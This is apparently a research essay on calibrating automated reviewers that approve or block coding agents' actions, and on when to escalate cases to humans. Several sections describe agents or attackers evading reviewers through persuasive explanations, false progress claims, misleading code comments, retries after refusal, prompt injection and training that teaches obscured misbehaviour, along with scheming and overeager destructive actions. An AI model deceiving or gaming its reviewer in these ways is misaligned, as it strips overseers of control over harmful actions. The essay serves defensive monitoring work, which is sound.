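Auditors are more likely to find misses if they check actions that are flagged at the cautious setting but not at the lenient one. In the example, there are about 810 of these, and about two are harmful. That is 0.26%, seven to eight times the rate among all allowed actions, so checking 100 of them has about a 23% chance of finding a harmful one. An audit limited to this group can't find the other 1.3 misses, which even the cautious setting allows, so some checks should still be random.

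Planted test cases measure the miss rate directly. The operator gives the reviewer proposed actions already known to be harmful, keeps them from running, and counts how many the reviewer allows. With 100 planted cases a week and a true miss rate of 17%, the reviewer should allow about 17. An alarm set at 25 or more allowed cases will go off in about 3% of weeks when the miss rate hasn't changed, and will detect a doubling of the miss rate within a week about 98% of the time. Random audits would need about 70,000 checks to detect the same change as reliably.

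Reusing the same cases makes changes easier to detect, because differences between cases no longer affect the comparison. Sunkavalli needed to re-mark only 20 fixed essays to detect four of the five version changes, but about 100 to detect the smallest shift. Zhang and Yang propose making about 200 calls on fixed cases before putting a new version into use. If most scores fall on one value, the operator should not deploy the new version. If the ranking has changed by more than repeated runs of one version would explain, the operator should rescore the cases or keep the old version. If the scores have only shifted together, recalibration is enough.

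Like other staged attacks, planted cases cover only the harms someone thought of. A fixed set can also exaggerate a change. One new version of Gemma was clearly stricter on Zhang and Yang's constructed test proposals, but the shift on the wider pool was about a third as large and could have been zero. An operator can reduce both problems by adding real misses to the set as they are found, while keeping a core of cases unchanged for comparison.

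Some changes should trigger recalibration even if no test has failed. Bista and colleagues advise freezing the whole scoring procedure, including the prompt, and recalibrating on at least 1,000 fresh legitimate cases after any change to the model or the prompt. With only 100 cases, their email classifier's false alarm rate averaged 0.6% but varied between samples by about the same amount, so some thresholds exceeded the 1% target. Harmless actions are plentiful, so these cases are easy to collect. Estimating the miss rate still requires planted cases and the few real misses that people discover.

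## Whether the agent under review can change the reviewer's confidence

A reviewer that misreads branch names will probably keep misreading them at about the same rate, so an operator can measure that rate and choose a confidence threshold that allows for it. This works less well when the agent under review writes what the reviewer reads. A coding agent writes the command, the file names, the code comments and, in many designs, an explanation of why the action is needed. If the agent words these differently, the reviewer can give the same deletion a different confidence score.

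Let $r(a, w)$ be the risk score for action $a$ with accompanying text $w$, and let $w_0$ be the text that came with the action when the operator collected the calibration cases. If the text later changes to whatever gets the lowest score, the new score is

$$r^*(a) = \min_{w} r(a, w) \le r(a, w_0)$$

A harmful action runs without human review when its score is below the threshold, so at a fixed threshold, explanations that lower scores can raise the miss rate but not reduce it. The proofs of a guaranteed error rate require new cases to be exchangeable with the calibration cases. That condition no longer holds, no matter how many calibration cases were used. A partial repair is to score each harmful test action with several explanations and calibrate on the lowest score. The guarantee then covers only the explanations tested, and the lower threshold sends more harmless actions to human review.

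The agent's wording can change for three reasons. An agent with no aim beyond the task may still persuade the reviewer by explaining itself well. Training or repeated attempts may favour whatever wording gets approved. Or the agent, or an attacker whose planted instructions it has read, may intend to deceive the reviewer. Most of the experiments concern persuasion and suggest that it takes no special skill.

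### What an ordinary explanation does

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, had 14 models judge proposed answers to questions about images, with or without a text supporting the answer. On average, the judges rejected 42.4% of the wrong answers when there was no text and 29.7% when there was a plain justification. Arguments built on 41 persuasion techniques had about the same effect.

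The judges chose among four verdicts, from "definitely incorrect" to "definitely correct", so each verdict also gave a rough measure of confidence. When a judge had called a wrong answer "definitely incorrect", adding an explanation led it to accept the answer in 36% to 39% of cases. Adding filler text unrelated to the answer did so in 10% of cases. A reviewer's high confidence in a rejection is therefore a poor sign that it would still reject the answer after reading a plausible explanation.

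The judges also rejected fewer correct answers, 12.6% instead of 23.3%. Cai and colleagues separate the judges' ability to tell right from wrong, $d'$, from their criterion, $c$, which is lower when a judge accepts more readily:

$$d' = z(R_{\text{wrong}}) - z(R_{\text{right}}), \qquad c = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[z(R_{\text{wrong}}) + z(R_{\text{right}})\big]$$

$R$ is the share of answers that a judge rejects, calculated separately for wrong and right answers, and $z$ converts a share into the matching point on the standard normal curve. Explanations lowered $c$ by 0.39 to 0.45 on average and left $d'$ roughly unchanged. Overall accuracy fell by less than two points, so someone who tracked only accuracy would hardly have noticed the change in $c$.

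For an operator, this has the same effect as moving the threshold. The table applies a shift of 0.39 to the earlier lenient setting, with 20 harmful actions in 10,000, a miss rate of 17% and a false alarm rate of 0.4%. The shift comes from questions about images, so the figures only illustrate the mechanism.

| Which actions come with a persuasive explanation | Harmful actions missed | False alarms | Total a person reads |
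|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.4 | 40 | 57 |
| All | 5.7 | 12 | 26 |
| Only the harmful ones | 5.7 | 40 | 54 |

If every action comes with an explanation, the queue shrinks by more than half, which looks like an improvement. Recalibrating on actions with explanations would restore the original error rates. But if only the harmful actions come with explanations, the queue hardly changes and no threshold restores both error rates. Bringing misses back to 3.4 would raise false alarms from 40 to about 120.

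Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had rejected more wrong answers than any of the other five proprietary models, rejected slightly more when the answers came with explanations. So did GPT-5.6 Luna, while the open models' rejection rates fell by about 20 points. But explanations did mislead Luna on a second dataset, so one good test result is not enough to approve a reviewer.

*Gaming the Judge* (2026) studies a setting closer to real agent work. The researchers took 800 records of agents working on 659 web tasks and had a model rewrite the agent's reasoning, leaving the actions and screenshots unchanged. Nine judges then decided whether the agent had completed its task. A more confident style typically raised the share of failures judged successful by 5 to 10 percentage points. False claims of progress raised it by 20 to 30 points for two of the judges, GPT-4o and GLM-4.1V, even though they could check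 the claims against the screenshots.

### Tone, doubt and self-justification

There is much better evidence that a hesitant tone hurts an agent than that a confident tone helps it. In *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2024) added phrases of certainty or doubt to answers without changing their content, and gave the judges a reference answer. GPT-4o accepted 92.7% of one model's correct answers in neutral wording, 91.2% with added certainty and 73.7% with added doubt. With added doubt, a small Llama model's acceptance rate fell from 95.0% to 47.8%, while GPT-4-turbo's rose by two points. Human judges were right about 87% of the time in all three versions.

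A reviewer with this bias would block an agent more often when the agent admits it isn't sure who owns a branch. Blocking may well be right in that case. But the agent would get more approvals if it left out its doubt, and the reviewer would then lose a useful warning.

Assertiveness has a larger effect when the text argues directly for a verdict. *Position Matters More Than Channel* (2026) gave a model notes arguing against its correct answers, and the model's error rate was 16 to 27 points higher when the notes were assertive than when they were hedged. The experiment used only one model, which was answering questions rather than judging. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) tested judges and found that assertive wording shifted outcomes by at most 2 points under the most resistant review procedure and by 8 to 14 points under the least resistant.

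Self-justification can also have no effect or make the verdict harsher. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026) had models play jurors, with and without a statement from the defendant. With Gemini 3 Flash as the juror, the statement left 80% of verdicts unchanged and made 15% milder and 5% harsher. With GLM 5, it left 71% unchanged and made 12% milder and 17% harsher.

### Whether the confidence score gives a warning

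If persuasion made the reviewer unsure, a confidence threshold could still send the case to a human. Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *Stability vs. Manipulability*, tested this on 100 pairs of chatbot responses with two older judges, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. After each verdict, they challenged the judge in favour of the response it had rejected, and the judges reversed 49% of their verdicts. The judges reported uniformly high confidence, even for verdicts that a challenge easily overturned. Challenges that cited an authority worked better than reasoned arguments, and they reversed verdicts even when the judge's confidence fell.

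It was easier to change these judges' verdicts than to push them towards a particular response. When Dutta and Moharir chose which response to argue for without regard to the first verdict, 19% of verdicts changed, but the judges moved towards the favoured response no more than after a neutral request to reconsider. The judges' confidence scores were uniformly high, so a threshold on them could hardly have identified the verdicts that would change.

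Asking a model for a confidence score may make it easier to persuade. In *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026), models were less resistant to persuasion in 12 of 18 model-dataset combinations when they had to give a score with each answer. This is another reason to ask for the score in a separate call.

The confidence score is also sensitive to wording. In *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, Obadinma and Zhu (2025) lowered models' average stated confidence by up to 30% through changes to their prompts, many of them small edits meant to preserve the meaning. The answers often changed too, and most of the defences they tried were ineffective or made matters worse. They worked mainly with two older models, Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5-turbo, which were answering questions rather than reviewing. Their attacks aimed only to lower confidence. A lower score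 takes up people's time, but raising the confidence of a wrong "allow" would be more dangerous, and they did not test how easy that is.

Disagreement between models may be a better warning that a verdict could change under pressure. *Jagged Judges* (2026), by researchers at Meta, tested whether nine frontier models would change their verdicts on borderline cases, mostly about safety and toxicity, when challenged. Repeated mild pushback changed about 20% of verdicts. Ten rounds with another model that adapted its arguments changed about half, and 70% of those changes were away from the correct label. The size of the initial majority among the nine models was a better predictor of which verdicts would hold (average correlation 0.59) than one model's consistency over repeated runs (0.42). An operator could therefore escalate cases on which several reviewers disagree, though this requires running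 all the reviewers on each case.

The borderline cases inflate some of these figures. On an ordinary sample from one dataset, the share of verdicts changed by scripted pushback was 5 to 13 percentage points lower, but the adaptive persuader changed as large a share as before.

### Retries and training

An agent can try again after a refusal. In Claude Code and Codex, the refusal comes with a reason, and Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex then finds an acceptable solution in more than half of cases. The approval alone doesn't show whether the new version is safer or only looks safer.

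Suppose a harmful action has a 17% chance of approval, and the agent submits new versions of it whose chances are the same and independent. The probability that one of three gets through is

$$1 - 0.83^3 \approx 43\%$$

The true figure is lower for versions that differ only slightly, because they will mostly get the same verdict. It could be higher for an agent that learns from the stated reasons. Both products limit the number of attempts by stopping after three refusals in a row. Trębacz and colleagues also monitor for agents that try to game the reviewer. They say they give the decision to a separate model partly because an agent optimised to finish its task is under pressure to treat an approval boundary as another obstacle.

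*Trusting the Tool* (2026), which concerns models that look for security flaws in code, cites a study in which misleading descriptions of code changes, refined over several rounds, hid 32 of 33 real vulnerabilities from automated reviewers. Blunt versions sometimes backfired because they raised suspicion.

Training can have the same effect more slowly, even if the agent doesn't intend it. Suppose a developer reinforces only the attempts that the reviewer approves, and the reviewer approves 29% of harmful actions that come with a reassuring explanation and 17% of those that don't. Each round of selection then multiplies the odds that a harmful action comes with such an explanation by about 1.7. If 10% of harmful actions have one at the start, about 60% do after five rounds.

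Real training is less direct than this arithmetic, but experiments give the concern some support. *Gaming the Judge* cites work by Baker and colleagues (2025) in which models trained against a monitor of their reasoning learned to obscure their misbehaviour. A confidence threshold calibrated before such training is based on behaviour that the agent has since changed.

### Hiding the agent's explanation

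Warning the reviewer about misleading text helps, and so does giving it tools to check the facts, but neither is sufficient. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) gave four judges an agent's full record and tools to run code or query databases, then added a false note saying that an expert had already reviewed the work. The note overturned up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts. The two Claude judges had found the right answer and then deferred to the note in 67% to 75% of their reversals.

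For Claude Sonnet 4.6, a one-line instruction not to defer to earlier verdicts cut these reversals from 18% to 5%. It also reduced how often a note corrected a mistake, from 30% to 12%. Because the note claimed outside authority, the experiment is better evidence about planted text than about an agent's own explanations. The effect was about half as large when the note appeared among the agent's messages. On four of the five datasets, a note that the work had failed did more damage than a note that it had succeeded, which is somewhat reassuring if the concern is wrongful approval. The exception was a set of fixes to real software, the kind of work a coding agent does.

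In Anthropic's auto mode, the reviewer gets the user's messages and the bare commands, but not the agent's prose, its descriptions of its own commands or the results they return. Anthropic removes the prose because an agent could write persuasive rationalisations, for example that the user had implicitly approved an action. It removes the results because planted instructions enter through them. If a file tells the agent to send passwords to an outside address, the reviewer can see without reading the file that the user never asked for this. A separate filter scans incoming material and warns the agent about suspicious content.

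When Anthropic put the agent's messages and the results back into the reviewer's input, the reviewer got worse at spotting overeager actions. Anthropic thinks this was partly because the agent's framing could then influence the decision. A version given only the commands missed the fewest overeager actions, but it blocked actions that users had clearly requested.

This design loses context, such as where the agent got the name of a job it wants to cancel. Anthropic accepts this in return for protection against planted instructions. In *Gaming the Judge*, hiding the agent's reasoning lowered the share of real successes that judges recognised by up to 13 percentage points. The equivalent for an action reviewer would be more false alarms. This need not conflict with Anthropic's result, because a judge of web tasks has to work out what each click was for, while most of a shell command's effect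 is usually clear from the command itself.

The source of the context seems to matter more than the amount. Anthropic's reviewer did worse when it was given the agent's text, but its miss rate on Apollo Research's synthetic attacks fell from 12% to 7%, mainly because the system supplied facts such as whether a repository is public.

### What the attack tests leave open

Anthropic warns against reading that 7% as the miss rate on real traffic, because the attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted. The figure may also understate the miss rate against attacks adapted to the hardened reviewer, since Anthropic doesn't report that anyone revised the attacks against that version. The commissioned test in which no prompt injection succeeded against auto mode has a similar limit, because its attacks had been optimised against Claude Opus 4.7, which was not among the models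 tested.

OpenAI's researchers report that people and automated attackers could sometimes mislead Auto-review into approving commands without the user's approval. Auto-review does well on fixed tests, and on the hard version of a monitoring benchmark it would have rejected at least one action in 96.1% of the runs. Trębacz and colleagues nevertheless say that it does not guarantee security and that nobody should treat it as protection against scheming, in which a model strategically hides its intentions. To address scheming, they recommend additional methods, including monitoring the agent's reasoning. Anthropic likewise regards such monitoring as complementary to reviewing actions, because it can reveal bad intent behind a harmless-looking action, while an action reviewer can stop a harmful action whose reasoning looks innocent.

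### When an action can be disguised

Defenders of reviewing bare actions can reply that an action is harder to disguise than an explanation, because a command has to delete the remote branches to do damage, whatever the agent claims about it. Auto mode's instructions rely on this when they tell the reviewer to judge a command's real effect rather than its surface. If the agent writes a program and then runs it, the reviewer judges the program. The argument is convincing for a single command whose effect is visible in its text.

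A reviewer can't ignore the agent's wording when the action itself is prose, because an email, a description of a code change or an instruction to another agent has its effect through its wording. Auto mode partly compensates for this when one agent hands work to another. It reviews the instruction at the handover, then checks everything the second agent did before the results come back, in case someone used planted text to take control of that agent.

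Code falls in between, because it contains names and comments as well as operations. The studies that *Trusting the Tool* cites disagree about how much this matters. In one, false safety claims in comments helped flawed code evade detection, and separating the code from its comments was a better defence than telling the model to distrust them. In another, misleading comments had no significant effect on frontier models across 100 samples. A further study of eight models found that labels and descriptions around the code mainly changed how readily the models flagged it, rather than how well they distinguished flawed code from sound code. Cai and colleagues found the same pattern with images.

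In other cases, a harmful action looks harmless without any disguise. A command that deletes a colleague's branch looks the same as one that deletes the user's own, and several harmless steps can add up to a harmful result. The reviewer also still sees the user's messages and can misread them. Such misreadings caused most of the misses that Anthropic examined.

Hiding the agent's explanations from the reviewer doesn't make new cases exchangeable with old ones. Retries and training can no longer select for persuasive explanations, but they can still select among actions. If the reviewer approves more actions after loosely worded requests such as "clean up the PR", an agent trained on approvals could learn to take its riskier steps after such requests. An operator should therefore draw calibration cases from sessions in which the current agent worked under the current reviewer, and collect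 new ones whenever the developer retrains either model.

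## Whether the human who receives the case does better than the reviewer

Sending an action to a person makes sense only if the person judges it better than the reviewer would have. If the reviewer would have allowed the action, a person can only add protection, and the operator has to decide whether catching more harmful actions is worth the time. If the reviewer would have blocked the action, a person can only release it. This frees some harmless actions that would have been wrongly blocked, but it also lets through every harmful one that the person fails to recognise.

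### One dangerous command among routine prompts

Anthropic compared auto mode with 1,053 professional testers, whom a research vendor hired for a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which never ran either way.

The testers refused 143 of the commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic reports that auto mode alone stopped 800 commands and the testers alone stopped 6, so both stopped 137.

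| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

For triage, the middle column matters more than the headline figures. People caught 14.6% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5.2% of those it allowed. If people's errors had been independent of auto mode's, people would have caught about 16 of its 116 misses instead of 6. The commands that auto mode missed seem to have been harder for people too.

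If an operator had asked a person about every command that auto mode allowed, the number of commands stopped would have risen from 937 to 943. If the operator had instead asked about every command that auto mode blocked, and followed the answer, the number would have fallen to 137. The second figure is probably too low, because people might look harder at a command if they knew the reviewer had objected to it, but it would have to rise by 800 to match auto mode alone.

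People also refused a smaller share of the dangerous commands as sessions went on, falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but the testers who reached 50 prompts may also have clicked fastest from the start, which would account for some of the drop.

Anthropic published these results in the announcement that made auto mode the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. Testers also worked in an artificial environment where approving a destructive command had no consequences for them, and a developer guarding a real database may be more careful. On the other hand, the testers knew they were being evaluated, though not for what, and the commands were more blatant than most of the overeager actions that agents propose. Most importantly, the study placed one dangerous command among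 routine prompts, so it provides no direct evidence about how a person would do with five selected cases a day.

Anthropic's analysis of real use supports the same conclusion. Anthropic had a model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained harm that the user had not explicitly requested and that was as serious as damage to a production database, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users choose their own mode, and the flagged sessions may differ between modes in other ways.

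Despite these figures, Anthropic recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. This is consistent with its earlier account of auto mode, where it called switching to the classifier "arguably a regression" for someone who checks every action carefully. The study measured how people handle a stream of prompts, and they may do far better with one important change and enough time to review it.

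### What approval rates can and can't reveal

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, which Anthropic takes as a sign that many click without reading. Giri and Raina report almost the same rate, 97.1%, for a week of sessions with Kiro's command-line version, which asked permission before 15.8% of the agent's actions.

The approval rate is weak evidence of how well people catch harmful commands. If 0.2% of prompts are harmful, a person who never errs will approve 99.8% of them. Real users refuse more often than that, probably because they also refuse harmless actions that take the wrong approach. Users who approve 97% of prompts could therefore be catching nearly all the harmful commands or almost none, and the only way to find out is to test them with commands known to be harmful.

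Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before it starts work, which suggests that people do engage when a decision concerns something they care about and is written in plain language. But a plan also gives them more to disagree with, so the gap between 39% and 3% overstates the difference in attention.

Some users avoid permission prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks altogether, and 13.4% of the Kiro sessions started with every tool trusted. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. For example, approving "python3 setup.py" looks routine but permits whatever code the script contains.

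Even attentive people can't catch harm that the prompt doesn't reveal. In a blog post about Anthropic's study, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) describes a software package whose instructions tell the agent to fetch "model files" with a command that actually steals data. He doubts that any version of auto mode could stop this, and a person reading the same command would have little more information.

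*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Sixty-four percent said they often approve at least one of seven types of action without close review. By type of action, the share ranged from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for accessing the internet and outside services.

Developers who carefully review most or all of the code that agents write were only slightly less likely than others to often approve some type of action without a close look (61% against 67%), and the gap could be chance. The habit was more common among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents than among those who didn't (70% against 43%), and the association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much each developer used agents. The sample isn't representative, and people may misjudge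 their own habits. Still, an operator shouldn't expect a warning about past incidents to make people read more closely.

Developers who habitually inspect diffs, the line-by-line records of what a change adds and removes, less often skipped close checks on destructive commands, changes to production settings and access to sensitive data. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check.

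Evidence from outside the companies that sell agents also suggests that scrutiny declines with practice. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests on public code projects. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier part of each reviewer's history to 36.8% in the later part. Comments per review fell by 22% from the first tenth of the reviewers' experience to the last. Approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell over the same months, so the reviewers weren't simply becoming more lenient in general.

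Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the agents may have improved, which would make it reasonable to approve more of their code. Even the later approval rate is far below 97%, so people who review a whole code change with their own project at stake evidently don't treat it like a permission prompt.

### The price of a fallible reviewer of last resort

Chow's rule, as applied earlier, assumed that the human never errs. Suppose instead that the human approves every harmless action and stops a share $h$ of the harmful ones. With $p$ as the probability of harm and the same prices as before ($H$, \$10,000 for a harmful action; $B$, \$20 for a wrongful block; $L$, \$2 for a look), asking now costs

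$$L + p(1-h)H$$

Asking is cheaper than allowing when this is below $pH$, and cheaper than blocking when it is below $(1-p)B$. Solving both conditions for $p$ gives a new band:

$$\frac{L}{hH} \;<\; p \;<\; \frac{B-L}{(1-h)H + B}$$

At these prices, the band depends on the catch rate as follows:

| Human catch rate | Ask above this probability of harm | Block above this probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
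| 100% | 0.020% | 90% |
| 99% | 0.020% | 15% |
| 90% | 0.022% | 1.8% |
| 50% | 0.040% | 0.36% |
| 13.6% | 0.15% | 0.21% |
| 5% | never | 0.20% |

As the person misses more harmful actions, the lower edge of the band hardly moves at first, but the upper edge drops sharply. If they miss one in ten, no case with more than a 1.8% chance of harm should go to them. At a 50% chance, asking them costs \$502 on average, nearly all of it from the harm they let through, while blocking the action costs \$10.

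At the catch rate of Anthropic's testers, the band runs only from 0.15% to 0.21%, and no reviewer's confidence is known to be precise enough to pick out actions in so narrow a range. The band vanishes altogether unless

$$h > \frac{L}{B} + \frac{L}{H}$$

which is about 10% at these prices. The testers were above this level early in a session and below it after 50 prompts. Their 5.2% on the commands that auto mode had missed is also too low.

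This is awkward for any scheme that escalates the cases a reviewer is least sure about, which are those where the chance of harm is near 50%. At these prices, blocking such a case already costs much less than asking a human, even if the human misses only one harmful action in a hundred. The conclusion depends heavily on the \$20 price of a wrongful block. A low price is realistic in auto mode, where a wrongful block usually leads to one retry, but it would be too low for an urgent repair during an outage.

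### Comparing the human and the model case by case

A confidence threshold uses only one side of the comparison. Researchers call the fuller approach learning to defer, and Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, cite Madras et al. (2018) and Mozannar and Sontag (2020) for it. Let $x$ stand for everything the system knows about an action. The system should hand the case over when

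$$E[\text{human's loss} \mid x] + L \;<\; E[\text{reviewer's loss} \mid x]$$

If all errors are equally bad and the effort of human review can be ignored, a case should go to the human when the human is more likely than the reviewer to be right about it. Because this rule compares the two, a low-confidence case may stay with the reviewer and a high-confidence one may go to the human.

In an invented example, a reviewer judges two actions. On a long, complicated shell command, the reviewer is right with probability 70% and a person with probability 60%. On a request to "clean up old branches", the reviewer is right with probability 90% and the user, who knows what they meant, with probability 99%. A confidence threshold of 80% sends the shell command to the person, who is less likely to be right, and leaves the branches to the reviewer, though the user would have done better. Learning to defer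 does the reverse. The two rules agree only if people's accuracy stays about the same from case to case, or at least falls more slowly than the reviewer's as the reviewer's confidence drops.

Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind found a task where that condition holds. Their model used web searches to check the accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by an AI system. Its confidence was the share of 50 runs that agreed. Several paid raters also checked each sentence.

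The model was right on 87.7% of the sentences and the raters' majority vote on 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the model's confidence was 62% or lower, the model was right on only 60.5% and the raters on 71.3%. Sending those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The researchers picked the threshold from among those that worked best on the same data, so the 1.6-point gain may be slightly overstated.

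A threshold can therefore send people the right cases even when the model is better on average. But these raters had advantages that the testers in Anthropic's study lacked. Checking was their whole task, they could search the web, several of them judged each sentence, and false sentences were common.

For agents' actions, the human's loss is the hardest part to estimate. The operator needs people's decisions on actions whose correct answer is known, including enough harmful ones to see which kinds people miss. The operator can collect these decisions by planting prompts that display dangerous text but are harmless, as in Anthropic's study. With 100 planted commands, an operator could estimate a catch rate near 50% to within about 10 points either way, but would learn little about how the rate differs between database commands and network requests.

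People's accuracy also changes, though Jain and colleagues point out that standard methods treat it as fixed. Their raters improved with practice, from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set of sentences, while Anthropic's testers got worse within a single session. If each extra case lowers the reviewer's attention to the next, a system that decides case by case will escalate too many, because it ignores how each review affects later ones.

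### Whether a shorter queue would help

Defenders of escalation can fairly reply that a good threshold would send people only a few cases a day, many of them harmful, each with a clear explanation. People might then catch far more than 13.6%. One reason to expect this is that people tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare in visual search tasks, such as looking for weapons in luggage scans. In the earlier example, the lenient setting made harmful actions much less rare, raising their share from 0.2% of all traffic to 29% of the queue.

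In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people who did not work in software supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the task called for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. One group decided on all 18 actions. For another group, a model allowed eight harmless actions and escalated the other ten, including all seven that went too far.

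| | Asked about everything | Asked about escalated actions |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions per person | 18 | 10 |
| Share of those that overreached | 39% | 70% |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% |
| Total time on decisions | 142 seconds | 120 seconds |

People with the shorter queue did no better. They spent about 12 seconds on each decision instead of 8 and blocked slightly less, though that drop could easily be chance. Another group wrote their own rules in advance, mostly choosing "ask me", and then approved two thirds of the overreach they were asked about.

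Eighteen decisions are too few for much fatigue to build up, and overreach was common in both queues, so the experiment couldn't measure the full benefit of going from hundreds of routine prompts to a handful. People may also have approved some actions because they were happy with them. More than 80% of people in both groups let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had requested but few would mind. Even so, people approved about four in ten of the unrequested actions when the descriptions were in plain language and named the data, recipient or sum involved.

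People who were asked about every action also wrongly refused about 6% of the actions that the task required. At \$20 for each wrongful refusal, that adds about \$1.20 to the \$2 cost of having a human look.

Even if a shorter queue raised the catch rate to 90%, asking people about the earlier queue of 57 actions, 29% of them harmful, would still cost more than blocking them all. At the prices above, asking about an average case from that queue would cost \$292, including the harm that people missed, while blocking it would cost \$14. People would have to catch more than 99.6% of the harmful actions for asking to be cheaper. A more accurate reviewer would strengthen the case for blocking the whole queue, because a larger share of the actions in it would be harmful.

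If a wrongful block cost \$2,000 instead of \$20, for instance because it delayed a repair while customers waited, asking people about the same queue would cost less than blocking it once they caught more than about 51% of the harmful actions. An operator choosing what to escalate should weigh the cost of a wrongful block against the cost of a missed harmful action. It is better to block doubtful actions that can wait and tell the agent why.

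People also have an advantage when the doubt is about what they themselves want, as with the old branches. A direct question such as "Do you also want to delete 14 branches that your colleagues can see?" could have a catch rate close to 100%. Most of the reviewer's misses that Anthropic examined came from misreading consent, so such questions could address its main weakness. Anthropic's testers and Yan's participants couldn't judge the cases by what they themselves wanted, because the researchers had given them their tasks. Both studies may therefore understate what a user can contribute.

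How the system words its question matters a good deal. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. They conclude that prompts should make an action's consequences and reversibility clearer and should separate what an agent is technically permitted to do from what the user intended. They also warn against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, since these may only reflect fatigue. A tool that stopped asking because of a tired user's approvals would let later actions go ahead without that user's review.

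### Showing people the reviewer's confidence

An escalated case could arrive with the reviewer's verdict and confidence attached, for example "allow, 60%". This seems helpful because the person can see that the reviewer is unsure, but it may also nudge them toward the reviewer's verdict.

Suppose a person working alone would stop 90% of harmful actions, but when shown the reviewer's verdict, follows it without further thought half the time. If the reviewer has correctly marked a harmful action "block", the person's catch rate rises to 95%. If it has wrongly marked the action "allow", the catch rate falls to 45%. Displaying the verdict therefore helps slightly when the reviewer was already right, but makes the person much less likely to catch the mistakes that escalation is supposed to correct.

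Jain and colleagues observed this pattern when they gave separate groups of raters different parts of the model's output for the low-confidence sentences. Raters who saw the model's reasoning and judgments were right on 84% to 86% of the sentences the model had judged correctly, compared with 71.3% for raters working alone. On sentences the model had judged wrongly, they did significantly worse than raters without help. Raters who saw only the overall judgment and the confidence score also relied too much on the model, though the evidence for that was weaker. Warnings that the rating might be wrong did not prevent this over-reliance.

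The display that worked best showed only the search results and selected quotations, without the model's verdict, reasoning or confidence. With this display, raters were right on 79.3% of the sentences the model had judged correctly and 64.0% of those it had judged wrongly. Unaided raters were right on 61.5% of the sentences the model had judged wrongly. Combining the model with a majority vote of raters who had this evidence raised overall accuracy from 89.3% to 91.3%.

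Even this benefit disappeared as the raters gained experience. In a later round, the evidence made no significant difference, and raters were less accurate with the full display, including judgments and confidence, than with no help. For an action reviewer, the equivalent evidence would be who last changed a branch, whether its contents exist elsewhere, and what the command would delete. The system can use the confidence score to decide whether to send a case to a person without showing that person the score.

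Experts can also be influenced in this way. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 specialists in causal inference analyse data and recommend a policy with an agent's help. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) identifies the agent as Claude Code. For each of several decisions, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour. On the analytical decisions, the specialists chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the agent had no influence.

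Both options were defensible, so following the agent was not an error. Specialists might resist more when one option is plainly dangerous. The agent also argued for its choice throughout the work, which is more persuasive than a confidence score beside a prompt. But many escalated actions are judgement calls too, and a person who adopts the option the reviewer favours on those delays the work without providing a second opinion.

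Asking people whether they made up their own minds won't reveal how much they defer to the agent. More than half of the specialists considered the final recommendation more their own than the agent's. When they justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. To measure deference, an operator could plant dangerous commands, use the same coin flip to decide whether each appears with "allow" or "block", and compare how often people approve them under each label.
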